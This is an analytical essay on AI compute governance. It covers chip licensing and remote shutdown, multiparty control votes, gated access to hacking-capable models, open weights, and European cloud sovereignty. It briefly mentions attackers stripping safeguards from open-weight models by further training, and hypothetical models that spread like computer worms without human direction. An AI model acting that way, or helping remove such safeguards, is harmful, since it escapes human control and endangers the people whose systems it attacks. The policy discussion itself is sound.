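Governments usually regulate how people use a product, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to do the same with AI. They argue that regulating use would come too late for the most severe risks. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, and thieves could steal a model that its developer never released. Small-scale use can also do great harm. If one person gets a model to design a pathogen, the design could spread to anyone.

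### The same lever in the wrong hands

Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. A regulator who can find, measure and switch off a reckless developer's cluster can do the same to a political opponent's. They also cite an Amazon estimate that running trained models made up 90% of its AI workload. Whoever controls compute to prevent dangerous training could therefore also interfere with much everyday use of AI.

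Nor does the argument settle who should be in charge. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" to cover decision-makers at AI companies as well as governments, and five of the paper's 19 authors were at OpenAI. They disagreed among themselves about which controls, if any, would be desirable. They did propose five limits on whoever holds the power:

- Leave small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing alone.
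- Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
- Use compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.
- Review regularly which technologies need control.
- Attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

These limits leave much room for judgment. The US remote-access rule of November 2026 starts at roughly 760 H100s, so it arguably respects the first limit, since few hobbyists or university departments rent that many. But above the threshold, a Chinese retailer needs a licence to run a sales chatbot, which hardly seems to justify acting in advance. Officials could reply that they can't tell a chatbot from a weapons project by looking at the chips. The procedural safeguards would probably do most to limit abuse, because a refused customer needs reasons, a hearing and a deadline to contest the decision.

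### A global pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes that governments build a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that could temporarily stop all training above a set amount of computation. The proposal is based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which combine legal bans with international inspection. One author works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

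Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the work roughly as a tax system does. Rule-makers would decide who may use large clusters and how many chips manufacturers may produce. Licensing and know-your-customer checks would block unauthorised runs before they start, much as an employer withholds income tax before paying wages. Auditors would later review supply chains and usage logs, and regulators could seize chips or fine a data centre that had broken the rules. To stop a run directly, hardware would be modified so that a cluster above the threshold could shut down automatically or on a remote command. They acknowledge that the hardware measures need more research and that the political will may not exist.

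The threshold would also have to change as training becomes more efficient. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that proposals often set it at 10^25 FLOP to begin with. An expert panel would then revise it, guided by tests of what models can do. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP after three years to stop equally capable models. A cluster of 760 H100s, which would need about a year to reach the original threshold, could reach the new one in seven weeks.

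So a pause that at first affected a few frontier developers would gradually extend to universities and ordinary businesses, unless regulators accepted more dangerous models. Extending it that far would conflict with Sastry and colleagues' advice to leave small-scale computing alone.

### Controls built into chips

Chip-based controls would let a seller or regulator keep some control over chips after the sale. Al Ramiah and colleagues include two main kinds in their plan.

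A location check is meant to confirm that a chip is still where its buyer said it would be. If a data centre in Malaysia buys 5,000 chips and resells them to a company that could not get an export licence, the exporter or a regulator would notice that the chips had moved, though someone would still have to decide what to do about it. The check need not reveal what the chips compute, so it can be much less intrusive than reading a customer's records.

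A chip with a renewable licence works fully only for a fixed period or amount of computation, after which its owner needs new permission. This gives the licensing body far more power, because it can stop the chips by not answering a renewal request. A company that owns its chips would then be in much the same position as one that rents them from the cloud.

The institution that issues the licences therefore needs careful design. If it gives a data centre 30 days' notice that it will not renew its licence, and an appeal takes four months, the chips sit idle for about three months even if the owner wins. A hospital that rents those chips loses its sepsis alerts during that time, even though nobody has accused it of anything. One solution is to let the chips run until the appeal ends, unless a court agrees that the danger is immediate. The institution would also have to guard against hackers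 and misuse by its own staff, since anyone who could block renewals could shut down data centres in many countries.

If the US government or Nvidia alone issued the licences, it could have unilateral authority over every buyer that had no other source of chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss "multiparty control" as one way to prevent risky training runs, and the same idea could limit the power to switch chips off.

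### Three votes out of five

Suppose five parties share the power to switch off a group of chips, and a shutdown needs the agreement of any three. Three refusals are then enough to block it. A government that controls two of the parties needs only one more on its side to switch chips off, or to block a shutdown it opposes.

Requiring more votes would make it harder for this government to switch off someone else's chips, but easier for it to protect its own:

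| Votes needed to switch chips off | Refusals that block it | Extra votes a government with two needs to act | Extra refusals it needs to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

If a shutdown needs four of the five votes, a government with two votes can alone block any shutdown, including one of its own dangerous project. If the chips instead run on licences that four of the five must vote to renew, the same government can switch off anybody's chips by refusing to vote.

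The parties also have to be independent of each other. On a panel made up of the US Commerce Department, Nvidia, OpenAI, the European Commission and a United Nations agency, the US government would control three of the five votes and need nobody else's agreement if it could tell Nvidia and OpenAI how to vote, as it told Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

### Who gets the models that can hack

Developers already exercise central control on a smaller scale over models that are good at finding security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Fortune reported that the first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and that Anthropic also admitted about 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software.

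Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It chose partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They included the payment-messaging network Swift, NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*. Each new member had to meet security requirements, but Anthropic's announcement did not specify them or describe a way to appeal a rejection.

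Anthropic says Glasswing's first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. If the model had been available to everyone, attackers could have found many of the same flaws before anyone fixed them. But Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. A small town's water company would probably not have qualified by itself, though it would benefit if a Glasswing partner made its software.

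Anthropic has since opened other routes. In August it made Mythos 5 available through its Claude Security product, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In October it reorganised its verification programme into three tiers, open to paying customers who pass its review, according to *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic says that applicants describe their security work and attest to their own security controls, and that individuals can get only the "Defense" tier.

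OpenAI's Daybreak has had two tiers since August. Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red is for advanced work, such as testing whether a flaw lets an attacker in. OpenAI says it decides whom to admit by weighing identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Individuals can apply only for Blue. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced in November, requires separate approval in addition to Red access. A contract or purchase does not guarantee access.

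The tier greatly affects how much hacking help a user can get. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced hacking work, such as getting past a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber, then the specialised model for Red, completed 95% of the requests, according to Shivam's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% with its standard safeguards and 2% through Blue. Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

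Refused applicants have little recourse. In August OpenAI told individuals that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". By late November it let people try again if the verification system offered them another attempt, but support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Blue because of its own technical error. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee that they would regain access.

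An independent researcher who loses access this way may have done nothing wrong, and can appeal to nobody outside OpenAI except perhaps a court. Some secrecy is reasonable, as with the government's customer list, but an outside reviewer could examine a refusal without revealing the checks to the applicant.

### The developers' interest in binding rules

A developer that restricts its own model can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that they could release them without safeguards. This is a good reason to want rules that apply to everyone. In its statement on Fable 5 the same month, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, which fits this reasoning.

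Anthropic would also gain commercially from such rules. It filed to go public in the same week that it expanded Glasswing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives 100 New Organizations Access to Mythos* (2026), and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Mandatory rules tend to favour large companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If safety tests and secure facilities cost every licensed developer $20 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. A ban on releasing unsafeguarded models would also remove some of Anthropic's cheapest competition.

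A company can profit from a rule that the public needs, so a commercial interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong. The details of the rule are better evidence of its purpose. If a rule exempts small developers and lets an outside body overrule the largest ones, it probably isn't meant to protect the largest from competition. Self-interest is a more likely explanation for a rule that gives existing developers seats on the licensing panel.

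### Powers that outlast the emergency

Governments often keep emergency powers long after the emergency. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis, and it was still in force more than 45 years later. Presidents also used emergency powers to keep US export controls in force after Congress let the law behind them lapse in 2001. They declared an emergency and renewed it every year until Congress passed a new law in 2018.

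A pause on AI training could easily go the same way. If no disaster happened, officials could say that the pause had worked, and nobody could prove that a larger model would have been safe. An agency with inspectors and a budget would have its own reasons to continue. Chips with built-in licences would stay in data centres for years, and a later government could use them against people it disliked.

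Defenders of central control reply that uncontrolled access could also cause catastrophic harm, some of it irreversible. Nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once thousands of people have copied them, whereas a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law. Sastry and colleagues mention future models that might spread like a computer worm, hacking through networks without anyone directing them. If such models are realistic, it would be reckless to wait for proof of harm before restricting access.

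This is a good argument for being able to stop the largest training runs, but a weaker one for controlling everything that needs chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, so even strict controls would miss them. Central control can also make people less safe. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that when the US government suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, technology leaders complained that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". They had an interest in saying so, but an attacker with another model would have kept working while the defenders waited.

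Controls on chips differ in what happens when nobody acts. If chips stop working unless someone renews their licences, a rogue developer can't simply ignore the regulator, but everyone else who uses the chips depends on the regulator too. If the restrictions end unless a legislature votes to renew them, the government has to keep justifying them, but a dangerous project might only have to wait for a vote to fail. A government could combine the two by requiring licences while the law is in force and unlocking the chips automatically if it expires. Legislatures can renew laws out of habit, as the export controls show, so even this would protect people only if enough legislators were willing to vote no.

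## The view that access should be spread widely

A licensing law that expires unless legislators renew it still leaves somebody in control of the chips until then. Some people want nobody to have that much control. They include campaigners who want to break up technology companies, programmers who want to publish powerful models, and heads of government who want their own data centres. They all complain about dependence, but their remedies often conflict.

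### Who is complaining, and about whom

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out compute, benefit whether or not it stays scarce. They control the supply if it does, and if models become more efficient, each answer costs less, so people ask for more answers, which the same companies provide. New cloud companies can also depend on large technology companies. When CoreWeave, a cloud start-up, went public in 2025, it depended almost entirely on companies it was trying to compete with, such as Microsoft.

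The claim about efficiency depends on demand. If the price of an answer falls by 80%, customers have to buy five times as many for the cloud companies' sales to recover. The institute quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who predicted that use would "skyrocket", but he had an interest in investors believing it. The institute's claim about distribution is stronger. Google can offer its Gemini models to everyone who uses its search engine, so it can gain from cheaper models even if Gemini isn't the best.

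Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, was more worried about regulators. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT, but people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes very powerful, everyone else has a reason to steal the model, bribe someone for it or take over the board that issues licences, which Howard called "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

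OpenAI's tests support part of this. The model it reserved for approved security professionals completed far more hacking requests than its general model did. Howard also expected developers to gain an advantage over governments, but that looks less likely now that the Commerce Department has made Anthropic withdraw its two best models.

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warns of "digital feudalism", a more ordinary form of dependence in which people can't properly inspect, adapt or control the digital services they use.

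Governments outside the United States and China mostly worry about other governments' control over AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* estimates that the US controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, warned that Europe's critical systems use other people's technology and "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Days after the US cut foreigners off from Fable 5, President Emmanuel Macron promised to speed up investment in French computing capacity, as Médias24's *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA* reported.

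### National capacity and the citizen

A government that has its own models and data centres can also use them on its own people, and if it owns everything it needs, no supplier can refuse it. Microsoft disabled services for an Israeli surveillance unit, and Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, though neither refusal did much to stop a determined government. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have monitored the Uyghur minority with cameras and software largely from Chinese companies, which are in a poor position to object.

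Howard's remedy avoids some of this because both a government's critics and its police can use published weights. But the police also have phone records and cameras that the critics lack, so having the same model doesn't make the two equally powerful.

Competition reformers object to national programmes for a different reason. In *European Digital Independence* (2024), the AI Now Institute questioned whether European public money was creating independent companies or deepening reliance on the companies that already dominate. A successful programme can also create a new dominant company. Mistral is France's leading AI developer. If France makes it the only serious European supplier, a start-up in Lyon that Mistral turns away is hardly better off than one that OpenAI turns away, although it can turn to a regulator and a court that can easily reach Mistral's managers.

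Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a 2026 letter in favour of open-weight models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Their support is awkward for other defenders of open weights, because several of these companies would profit. Anyone who downloads a large model still has to buy Nvidia's chips or rent them from a company like Amazon.

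### Separating clouds from models

Competition reformers often propose structural separation, which stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that rely on it. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because a railway that also sold coal could overcharge rival mines. A similar rule for AI would make Amazon choose between renting compute to model developers and selling its own models.

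Separation would remove Amazon's motive to use a rival's usage records against that rival. The developer would still depend on one of a few cloud providers, which could raise its prices or carry out a government order. Separation could also reduce competition, because Google's models are among the few serious alternatives to OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

The EU has begun with milder measures. Its Data Act makes it easier to switch cloud providers, and in November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether two cloud companies should face the extra duties of "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act. According to the Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), no cloud company had gatekeeper status by June 2026. The Commission also points out that the right to switch providers does not by itself create European alternatives.

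### Publishing the weights

An open-weight sepsis model would free the hospital from the developer's changing terms, but the hospital would still need chips to run it and would need the developer again for a newer version.

Many users now get these models from China. Clubic's *Face au protectionnisme du G7, la Chine déroule sa vision pour l'IA* cites a study in which Chinese models made up 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.9% on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A Brazilian company that builds on a Chinese model can't make the developer publish the next one, but neither the developer nor Beijing can take back the copy the company already has.

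The freedom to run a model is worth less to people who can't afford the hardware. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and spread to more people, with AI systems, which keep getting bigger and moving into larger data centres.

Howard would regulate how people use models and leave development alone. He would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would secure the equipment a criminal needs, such as DNA printers. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But he thought thieves could easily copy models, so a developer that never releases a dangerous model may still be unable to keep it from criminals.

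### Public machines

Governments can also build computers and share them among researchers and companies. The EU and its member states are building nineteen "AI factories", or public computing centres, according to Alliancy's *Au salon Adopt AI, l'Europe prêche la souveraineté*. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for much larger "gigafactories", for which it hopes to raise €20 billion in public and private money (Mayer Brown, *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act*, 2026). Konwinski wants a research commons with enough resources to compete with the leading companies (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, 2026).

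A public facility frees its users from commercial clouds but makes them depend on whoever allocates the machine's time, which may be a fair committee with published criteria or a ministry that favours some universities. The chips usually still come from Nvidia. Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. If one project used all of them at 40% of their maximum speed, a 10^25 FLOP training run would take about eight weeks and a 10^26 run around eighteen months, and nobody else could use the machine during that time.

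The UK also plans a sovereign model. If the government held the weights and ran them on British machines, no foreign developer could withdraw the model. But Britain would still need American-designed chips to train a successor, and British ministers would decide who could use the model.

### Networks of privately owned chips

Some people would rather connect chips that thousands of individuals and small companies already own. In *We watched social media concentrate. The same thing is happening in AI*, Liberman and Liberman (2026) argue that an open network would make the big cloud companies "optional". They created Gonka, a network of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. Howard, who was not selling such a network, claimed in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI, and that gamers could pool their machines to train models.

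Slow connections make training a model on scattered chips much harder than their combined computing power suggests. The chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model. If the model has 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A data-centre link that carries 400 gigabits a second can transfer that in four seconds, while a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second needs almost four and a half hours.

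Engineers can let the chips work alone for longer between exchanges of data. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on about a trillion word fragments. The chips were spread across three continents, but they were data-centre chips rather than gamers' graphics cards. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment, so the run needed roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

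Running a finished model is easier to spread across many computers than training one, and the Libermans designed Gonka for that. Its customers no longer depend on one cloud company's decision to keep their account open. But a hospital using Gonka would have to send patient records to machines whose owners it may know nothing about. An open network can also become concentrated. A few groups of miners now produce most new blocks in Bitcoin, which the Libermans take as their precedent.

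### Europe's sovereignty package

The European Commission published its technological sovereignty package on 3 June 2026. It consists of two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act, and plans for open-source software and energy. According to the Commission, European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies have more than 70%. The Commission wants the European share to reach 30%, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*.

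The cloud law would sort services into four levels, and national governments would decide which level each kind of public work needs. Blancato, in *EU Tech Sovereignty Package Policy Brief*, explains which companies could qualify:

- **Level 1:** The big American clouds qualify.
- **Level 2:** American companies could qualify through joint ventures in which a European partner holds the majority.
- **Level 3:** American companies do not qualify unless the Commission makes an exception.
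- **Level 4:** The service must be under full EU control. Only about 1% of public-sector data would need this level.

If the hospital moved its sepsis model from an American cloud to a Level 4 one, a US order to its old provider could no longer stop the alerts. But if the software still sent queries to an American developer's model, the US government could cut off access to that model instead. The hospital would need both a European cloud and a model it could run there, and even then the cloud company would probably have to import its chips.

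The proposal excludes some foreign providers to reduce the risk of a "kill switch" or foreign spying, and the Centre for European Reform (2026) stresses that this differs from a rule to buy European. Blancato thinks the law could even strengthen American companies, because it would create zones where data centres get permits within twelve months, and American companies have the most money to build there. He adds that they could seek contracts in countries that enforce the rules leniently. The European Parliament's draft report of November 2026 tries to prevent this with common standards and accredited auditors. It would also extend the levels to critical activities at private companies, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*.

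None of this is law yet. The full Parliament plans to vote in April 2027, and the target for final adoption is late 2027, according to Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

Most of the money is also only a target. The Commission wants €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from private investors, and €120 billion for chips by 2035, according to a draft reported in Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy*. The chip money includes about €30 billion for a factory that would begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists another €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories.

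### Macron's call to pool capacity

On 22 September 2026, Macron told the UN General Assembly that countries unwilling to become vassals of the US or China should pool their compute and investment to build a frontier open-source model, according to Interfax's *Макрон предостерег от монополии США и Китая на ИИ*. GZERO Media reported that he invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states, among others, to join. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* argued earlier that year that such countries probably couldn't catch up on their individual budgets.

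Pooling would spread the cost but make the members depend on each other. The government that hosts the main data centre could stop a training run or take the weights. Free-riding is another difficulty, because India could download an open-source model without paying for it. The coalition might have to offer its funders something extra, such as early access, and it would then be favouring some customers itself.

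A coalition meant to reduce dependence on the United States would also need advanced chips, and it would need US permission to supply them to some of its likely members. Two months after Macron's speech, BIS required licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, and the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement.

In November Macron also proposed raising about €50 billion over five years and building one gigawatt of capacity by the end of 2028 to keep Mistral at the frontier, according to ABC Color's *Macron apuesta por la francesa Mistral para competir con EEUU y China* (2026). That is more than twice Mistral's valuation of €21 billion, and the company expects revenue of at least €1 billion for 2026, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026). A gigawatt could power about 700,000 H100s, including their servers, networking and cooling. Running at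 40% of their maximum speed, those chips would finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four days, so Mistral could train a very large model if it got the money.

At a Paris summit in December, Mistral and ASML agreed to build up European computing capacity. Macron said the companies' projects did not yet have timelines or budgets. A separate group of 80 companies presented projects worth more than €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

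### What $600 billion would buy

GZERO Media reported that sovereignty in cloud computing and AI could cost Europe close to $600 billion over ten years. The figure comes from *Digital Sovereignty*, a CEPA article by Nicklas Lundblad, who used to lead public policy work at Google DeepMind. He estimated a cost of at least €500 billion ($582 billion). His sums, which he called a "back-of-napkin calculation", could be wrong by 40% in either direction, which gives a range of €300 billion to €700 billion.

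The $600 billion does not cover independence in chips, office software or online services. Adding those, more staff and lost economic output brings Lundblad's total to €3.6 trillion. Almost half of this, €1.7 trillion, is lost output, because he assumes that European businesses would have to use worse tools, which would cost 1% of GDP every year. That seems too high for the current proposal, which mostly concerns what public bodies buy. A smaller problem is that, in his chip estimate, he adds €408 billion for factories to €200 billion for their supply chain and gets €680 billion rather than €608 billion.

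Other estimates cover different things:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CEPA | €500 billion | Cloud and AI |
| CEPA | €3.6 trillion | All digital technology, including lost output |
| European Commission | €320 billion | Data centres and chips |
| Supporters of independence | €300 billion | A full set of European alternatives |
| Implement Consulting Group | About €400 billion | Cloud investment |

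CERRE's *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness?* (2025) cites the supporters' figure, and Google Cloud collaborated on Implement Consulting Group's *European digital sovereignty*. Both sides have reasons to choose numbers that suit them, since supporters want the project to look affordable and its success would take business from Google.

A reasonable rough estimate for the cost of a large European cloud and AI industry that still imports most of its advanced chips is $600 billion. Spending €50 billion a year would take about 0.3% of the EU's GDP, which Europe could afford if investors expected a return. CERRE puts the digital part of the EU's proposed competitiveness fund at about €55 billion in total, so public money alone would not be enough.

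### Copies that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that they also reach people who want to do harm, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. A company can close a criminal's account, but if he has the weights on his own machine, he can often remove the model's safeguards with a little further training.

Anthropic, which did not sign the open-weights letter, supported only open models that "don't have dangerous capabilities". Astral Codex Ten writes that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that happens, Anthropic's support could soon exclude the most capable open models.

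Howard answers that most people are not criminals, and that wide access lets more experts find and fix problems. The argument is fairly convincing for software flaws, because a programmer who finds one can publish a fix that protects millions of people. It is less convincing for pathogens, because vaccines take months to make and distribute, and one person could start an outbreak no matter how many honest biologists had the same model.

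People who favour wide access also reply that central control has its own dangers. If three companies hold all the best models, a thief, a corrupt executive or an aggressive government has only a few targets. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who can work at the frontier. Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, reject the choice between a few powerful laboratories and open models without adequate safety oversight. Their position is sensible for most models, but a developer whose model could help someone make a pathogen still has to decide whether to publish it.

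Experiments could help developers decide whether to publish a model's weights. Researchers could give one group of novices an open model without safeguards, a second group a restricted commercial model and a third only a search engine, then set all three a harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. If the first group did no better than the others, publishing the weights would probably add little risk. If only the first group succeeded, the developer would have a strong reason not to publish. For hacking, investigators could also record which models attackers used and whether defenders had already fixed the flaws they targeted.

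The harm from restricted access also needs measuring, and it is easy to overlook because it is spread among many people. Useful evidence would include how many legitimate users gatekeepers refuse, how long those users go without a service, and whether prices or terms worsen when few companies have the best models. Evidence of frequent, harmful refusals would strengthen the case for publishing models that add only a little risk, but it would take much more to justify publishing one that helped novices make a pathogen.

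For models that can hack computer systems, delaying the release of the weights might reduce both dangers. A developer could give defenders early access, wait while they fixed the most serious security flaws, and then publish the weights. An outside body should probably set the release date, because the developer could keep postponing it for as long as the model made money.

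## Can those who are cut off go elsewhere?

Published weights help someone who has lost a service only if they can get chips to run the model and move their work over before they lose too much money. That depends on how many other suppliers there are and how long switching takes. Researchers have measured the number of suppliers in several ways, and their figures are easy to misread because each is a share of something different.

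### Chips, ownership, clouds and models

The size of Nvidia's lead in AI chips depends on what is counted. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Nvidia sold about half of them, but its chips supplied more than 66% of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* puts Nvidia's share at 88%, but it counts only GPUs, which excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. These do the same work and are the main alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

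These alternatives are growing quickly. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing capacity as 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But TSMC manufactures nearly all of the chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design, so a company that loses access to TSMC has very few alternatives, unlike one that falls out with Nvidia. US export controls force Huawei to use a different manufacturing chain, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

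Ownership of the chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is measured in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that can do twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, whoever uses them.

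OpenAI and Anthropic use a lot of compute but own very little of it. At the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that, together with xAI, they probably used less than 4 million of the roughly 16 million then running. Much of the other three-quarters of the world's AI compute is unavailable to anyone looking for capacity, because its owners need some of it for search, advertising and their own models, and other customers already rent much of the rest.

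American companies supply 75% of the world cloud market, according to *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS. That figure covers cloud services in general, such as file storage and website hosting, so it isn't a share of AI compute. Customers can also rent AI chips from smaller companies. Epoch AI lists dozens of them, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. However, Microsoft gets some of the compute it rents to customers from such companies, so a customer it refuses may find that a smaller cloud has already promised its chips to Microsoft.

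There is no equally good measure for frontier models. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, which makes the market look very concentrated. But revenue can understate how widely Chinese models are used, because several Chinese developers publish their weights, and someone who runs a downloaded model may pay the developer nothing. Chinese models were slightly ahead of American ones in downloads from Hugging Face. Neither measure shows a customer whether the second-best model is good enough for its work.

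### Where the Oxford numbers came from

In September 2026, GZERO Media reported that nine companies controlled about 70% of the market for "AI computing hubs". It wrote that American companies ran 87 hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, and that the US and China together controlled 90% of global computing power. It attributed the hub figures to a recent Oxford report.

The counts come from *AI Compute Sovereignty* by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), which sampled nine leading public cloud companies that together had about 70% of the global market. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* included the counts in June 2025, more than a year before GZERO used them.

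According to The Decoder, the researchers checked the nine companies' customer websites to see where each offered AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported that they found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centres, and that 132 of them had AI chips. Those 132 are the total of the 87, 39 and six regions. A region with 500 AI chips would count the same as one with 100,000.

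The 90% figure seems to have changed meaning as it was repeated. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that American and Chinese companies operate 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. That is a share of data centres, not of computing power, and it excludes data centres that serve only their owners. Meta, for example, owns a great deal of AI compute but has no cloud division.

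The American share varies from 20% to 72% depending on the denominator:

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI-equipped cloud regions on its territory | 26 of 132 (20%) | 22 of 132 (17%) |
| AI-equipped cloud regions its companies run | 87 of 132 (66%) | 39 of 132 (30%) |
| AI compute that has ended up in the country since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The top two rows use the Oxford counts and the bottom row uses Epoch's estimate. ITPro reported that 27 AI-equipped regions are in the EU, more than in the US. But European companies run only six such regions worldwide. If Washington ordered American cloud companies to refuse a customer, that customer would gain little from having those companies' data centres nearby. The Oxford counts help identify which government can give orders to a data centre's operator, but they are a poor guide to its capacity.

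People in countries without a cloud region can still have access to AI chips elsewhere. In Africa, only South Africa had AI chips in the public clouds the researchers studied, but a company in Nairobi can rent chips in Johannesburg or Frankfurt. The company would depend on a foreign operator, a foreign government and an international cable, though it may never have trouble with any of them.

### How cloud credit ties a developer to its investor

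Some AI developers could find another cloud provider but have already committed their spending to their current one. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes such deals. It examines three partnerships, using internal documents and public reports. Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

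In return, the developers agreed to spend billions on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested. FTC staff call this "circular spending" because much of the investor's money comes back as revenue.

Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of shares in a developer, which must in return spend $800 million on that company's cloud over five years. If the service costs $400 million to provide, the cloud company makes a $400 million profit on it and has effectively paid $600 million for the shares. The developer gets chips that it might not otherwise have been able to afford. But if another cloud company offers better terms after two years, when the developer has spent $320 million, the developer must still spend the remaining $480 million with the first.

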